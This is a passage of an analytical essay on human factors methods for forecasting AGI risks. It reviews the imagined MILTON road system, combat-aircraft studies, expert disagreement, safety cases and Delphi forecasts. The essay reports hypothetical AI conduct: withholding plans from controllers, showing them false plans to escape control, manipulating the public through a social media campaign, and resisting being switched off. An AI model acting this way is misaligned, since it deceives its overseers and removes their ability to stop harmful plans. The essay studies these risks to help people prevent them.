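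System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of information. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews it among the techniques that AGI companies could borrow from other safety-critical industries. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, and examines how each command could lead to a loss. Someone may fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the command to close the valve, the analyst would quickly think of someone closing it during a fire, when the fire brigade needs the water. An analyst who breaks information links would find that case only if she thought of a missing message that could cause it. However, she would be more likely than the STPA analyst to notice the residents, who control nothing but need to know when to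 stop drinking the water.

### An AGI that runs the roads

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, give the fullest account of the broken-links method applied to AGI. They imagined MILTON, a system that the government of an Australian state would use from about 2050 to manage its roads. It would control driverless vehicles, road signs and surveillance, while some people still drove themselves. Its goal would be a safe, efficient, environmentally sustainable and affordable transport system.

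The researchers designed MILTON in three online workshops, using published research, an existing model of Australia's road system and their own experience. Six of them then spent two days drawing the networks, which had five broad tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. One researcher broke the links, a second checked the results and the rest of the team reviewed them.

They found 363 risks, 141 of them from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. One risk can belong to several of these categories:

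| Kind of risk | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these risks would be familiar to someone who runs a traffic control centre today. For example, carmakers can't use crash data to design safer cars if the data don't reach them. About 6% of the risks concern MILTON's escape from human control. In one, MILTON doesn't pass its plans to its controllers, so they can't stop a harmful plan. The researchers consider public relations a new finding for AGI research. If MILTON didn't explain its performance to the public, people might stop trusting it and demand its removal.

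In the paper's most alarming scenarios, MILTON has all the information it needs, so the harm does not come directly from broken links. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might run a social media campaign to get human drivers off the road, partly because social media and personal apps were among the best-connected agents in their network. They also think it might eventually recommend abolishing the road system. A method based on finding missing information is poorly suited to identifying the harm that a well-informed system could do.

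The paper's description of its network of agents also doesn't match the number of links it reports, which could make the analysis harder to repeat. The paper describes the network as containing only MILTON's exchanges with other agents. With 33 agents, there could be at most 64 of those, 32 in each direction, but the paper reports 546 links. The researchers may have calculated the statistics from a larger network than the one they used to find risks.

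McLean and colleagues propose giving MILTON more complete training data and some common sense for judging whether data are accurate, and limiting how much priority it may give any one goal. They also want its controllers to see what it knows, what it is simulating and what it plans. A regulator could test a display of this information with representative controllers, much as in the waterworks test. The display would help if MILTON simply failed to pass on its plans, but if MILTON had the goal of escaping control, it could display false plans.

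### An AGI that flies combat aircraft

The same group imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) identified risks by breaking nodes in a work domain model. They found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values or became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performed poorly. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion with three methods in *Summoning the demon?*. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because largely the same people applied all the methods to the same imaginary aircraft.

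Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, used broken nodes and broken links together and sorted the results into five categories. The examples here are invented:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The aircraft mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher |
| Goal alignment | Told to protect a convoy, it destroys a bridge that civilians need to escape |
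| Super-intelligence | Its tactics are so complicated that the commander can't judge whether to approve them |
| Over-control | The commander has to approve every turn, and a missile hits the aircraft while it waits |
| Enfeeblement | After ten years, nobody in the air force can plan a mission without it |

"Over-control" could have more than one meaning, and in the example it means too much control by people. If that reading is right, preventing one category of failure can make another more likely. A commander who approves every turn may prevent a goal alignment failure but lose the aircraft through over-control.

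Salmon and colleagues think that existing design processes in defence can deal with most of the sub-optimal performance risks. They describe goal alignment and super-intelligence as risks that conventional safety management has never encountered, but this is only partly true of super-intelligence. The operators Bainbridge described already faced a mild version of it when they had to check computers that made better decisions than they did, but those computers had no goals and would not have resisted being switched off.

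The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes three kinds of controls that the group wants. The first kind applies to developers. The second goes inside the AGI, such as morals and decision rules, and the third belongs to the wider system, such as regulation, monitoring and maintenance. The first and third kinds resemble controls that aviation already has, so authorities could begin work on them without knowing how an AGI will function.

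Real aircraft have moved closer to the imagined one. According to the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), an Anduril YFQ-44A drone located and targeted a digital threat by itself in a California test, then launched a missile under human supervision. The drone isn't an AGI, but its supervisors already need enough time and information to stop a mistaken launch.

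### Do human factors researchers agree about AGI?

In 2023, ten human factors researchers, including Salmon, McLean, Read and Hancock, separately answered the same three questions about the main risks of AGI, the concepts that matter for its design and what their field should do. In their joint summary, they reported a clear consensus that AGI could seriously threaten people's health and wellbeing, but their individual answers show less agreement.

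Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University rejected the premise that AGI is possible. She thinks that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that engineers can't replicate a human being, just as they can't replicate a dog's sense of smell. She would rather have narrow AI that does one job very well, like a dog trained to find either drugs or bombs. If AGI means a copy of the human mind, Cooke may still be right. But AGI is usually defined only by what AI can do, and on that definition her view is much harder to defend in late 2026, given the range of difficult tasks that general-purpose models now perform. Her advice is still good for some purposes, such as a waterworks' dosing system, which doesn't need general abilities.

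Mary Cummings of George Mason University was more worried about people who think AGI has already arrived. She described Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat because their cars could steer themselves for a while. She also called ChatGPT unquestionably narrow and basically a statistical pattern-matching tool. That description is out of date, but the later investigation of Autopilot crashes supports her worry. Better AI could make over-trust worse by giving users less reason to check its answers. But people can also trust good advice too little, as the professionals did in the hiring and lending experiment.

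Read argues that once superintelligent systems are everywhere, people probably won't be able to monitor them directly, and the systems will design their own interfaces. She therefore expects two of her field's traditional concepts, workload and usability, to become less important than how laws, organisations and technology develop together. Both still matter a great deal in 2026, because people have to read an AI agent's requests and decide which to refuse. If Read is right about later systems, a takeover test will become useless for the most powerful AI, because every operator will fail it. Regulators would then have to decide whether to allow a system that nobody can supervise, and Bainbridge's answer for some process plants was not to build them.

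McLean found that most of his field's methods take too long to apply and show a system at only one moment. For example, describing MILTON at a single moment around 2050 took several workshops and rounds of review. Methods based on hierarchies, such as STPA, also may not suit systems that work more like networks. He wants simulations that can run many times. Tony Carden, another of the ten, suggested that AI could handle the large volume of analysis, which is far more realistic now than it was in 2023. An AI agent could quickly break every link in a network and repeat the work after each update. People would still have to decide what belongs in the network and check the results, and their attention would fade as they read 363 machine-written risks.

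Several of the ten thought they had plenty of time. McLean wrote that AGI was "still a long way off", and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton thought it was probably some way off. Progress since then makes a date like 2050 look late. This strengthens Hancock's complaint that standards arrive too slowly, and is also a reason to analyse the systems that companies are building now, using imaginary ones as a supplement. Carden's view supports this approach, because he expected AI to become general step by step, which would let analysts look for new risks each time a system gained an ability.

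### How could these analyses enter regulation?

The most direct way to use human factors evidence is through risk assessments that developers must already carry out. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, notes that California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and a bill in the US Senate all address loss of control over AI. Companies mostly approach such risks by testing what a model can do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains that they treat certain capabilities as precursors to risk. A capability test can show that a model can deceive its controllers, while a broken-links analysis examines who would notice, whom they would tell and whether that person could stop it. A regulator could require both from a company that wants its model to run a waterworks.

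The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or the water supply, so a European MILTON would need a risk management system. The Act exempts military systems, so it would not apply to the combat aircraft. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a shared method for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons, adapted from the framework of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

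A list of risks can also form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, supported by evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide such a case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the waterworks, it might begin like this:

- **Claim:** unsafe water will not reach the supply main.
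- **Argument:** for every failure in the analysis, either an independent monitor closes the valve or the operator has at least eight minutes to do so.
- **Evidence:** engineers' tests of the monitor, and sessions in which operators faced the failures without warning.

Aviation and the nuclear industry can rely on safety cases because their systems have fixed specifications and change slowly. Lee and colleagues explain that it is harder to make a safety case for AI because developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, and an outside supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. They therefore want companies to keep updating the case as new test results and monitoring data come in. The waterworks could go further and treat its safety case as invalid after any model update until someone has repeated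 the affected tests.

A safety case covers only the risks its writers have thought of, and the company has an incentive to identify few. A regulator could reduce this problem by hiring an independent team to do its own analysis and comparing the team's list of risks with the company's. The argument for the waterworks would not hold if the team found a failure that left the operator only three minutes to respond.

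Incident reports could show which forecasts are coming true. The OECD's monitor already separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which harm is plausible. The OECD's *Northrop Grumman Unveils Project Talon Autonomous Combat Drone* (2025) classes the drone as a hazard because nobody has been hurt. The hazard category is very broad, since almost any armed drone could plausibly hurt someone. A regulator would learn more from near misses, such as a shift on which the AI lowered the pressure before the operator knew of the plan. The reporting form could include a question about each forecast risk.

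### Can anyone validate the forecasts?

McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside their team validated the analysis of MILTON, and explain that no experts were available because nobody was developing such a system. Outsiders could still have checked much of the analysis. Its 33 agents included police officers, insurers and bus companies, who could have told the researchers whether they would need the information assigned to them.

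A second team could also analyse the same system independently. Suppose one team lists 60 risks, the other lists 50, and 30 risks are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's risks. If it also found half of the risks the first team missed, its 50 risks are half of the total, which would be about 100. The two teams have listed 80 between them and missed about 20. People trained in the same method tend to overlook the same things, so the number missed would probably be higher.

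The hardest test is whether the forecast failures happen. Researchers could give analysts only the documents from before an existing system entered service, then compare the failures they forecast with the incident record. The analysts would have to be unfamiliar with the system's failures, because anyone who has read about the 737 MAX, for example, would already know to look for the fault in MCAS. A forecast risk that never occurred would be hard to score, since someone may have prevented it. Even a good result would mostly support the method for ordinary breakdowns, because there are no incident records for superintelligent systems.

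Another approach is to ask many experts for probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, and all 24 above 5%.

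"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output), or severe intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of human extinction.

The Delphi study and the MILTON analysis have nearly opposite strengths. The Delphi experts estimated probabilities and a date, but a regulator can't tell from "10%" which message has to reach which operator. In the MILTON analysis, McLean and colleagues identified 363 specific failures but didn't estimate how likely any of them was. The Delphi study also involved far more people, including staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, while a single team did the MILTON analysis. A regulator could use the experts' ratings to choose which systems to analyse first, and the broken links from the MILTON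 analysis to decide what to require of them.

The experts also thought that users and the public are most vulnerable to these risks, and that public authorities and developers of general-purpose AI are most responsible for addressing them. This fits the FDA's preference for removing a hazard over warning the user about it.

The Delphi forecasts will be easier to check than MILTON's, but the results won't be conclusive. If the 18 risks each had a 10% probability and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, so the chance could be much lower. Governments may also introduce new rules before 2030, and the experts' main estimates would then describe conditions that never occurred. Even if the risks were independent, there would be a 15% chance of no catastrophe,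 so five years without one would be only modest evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.
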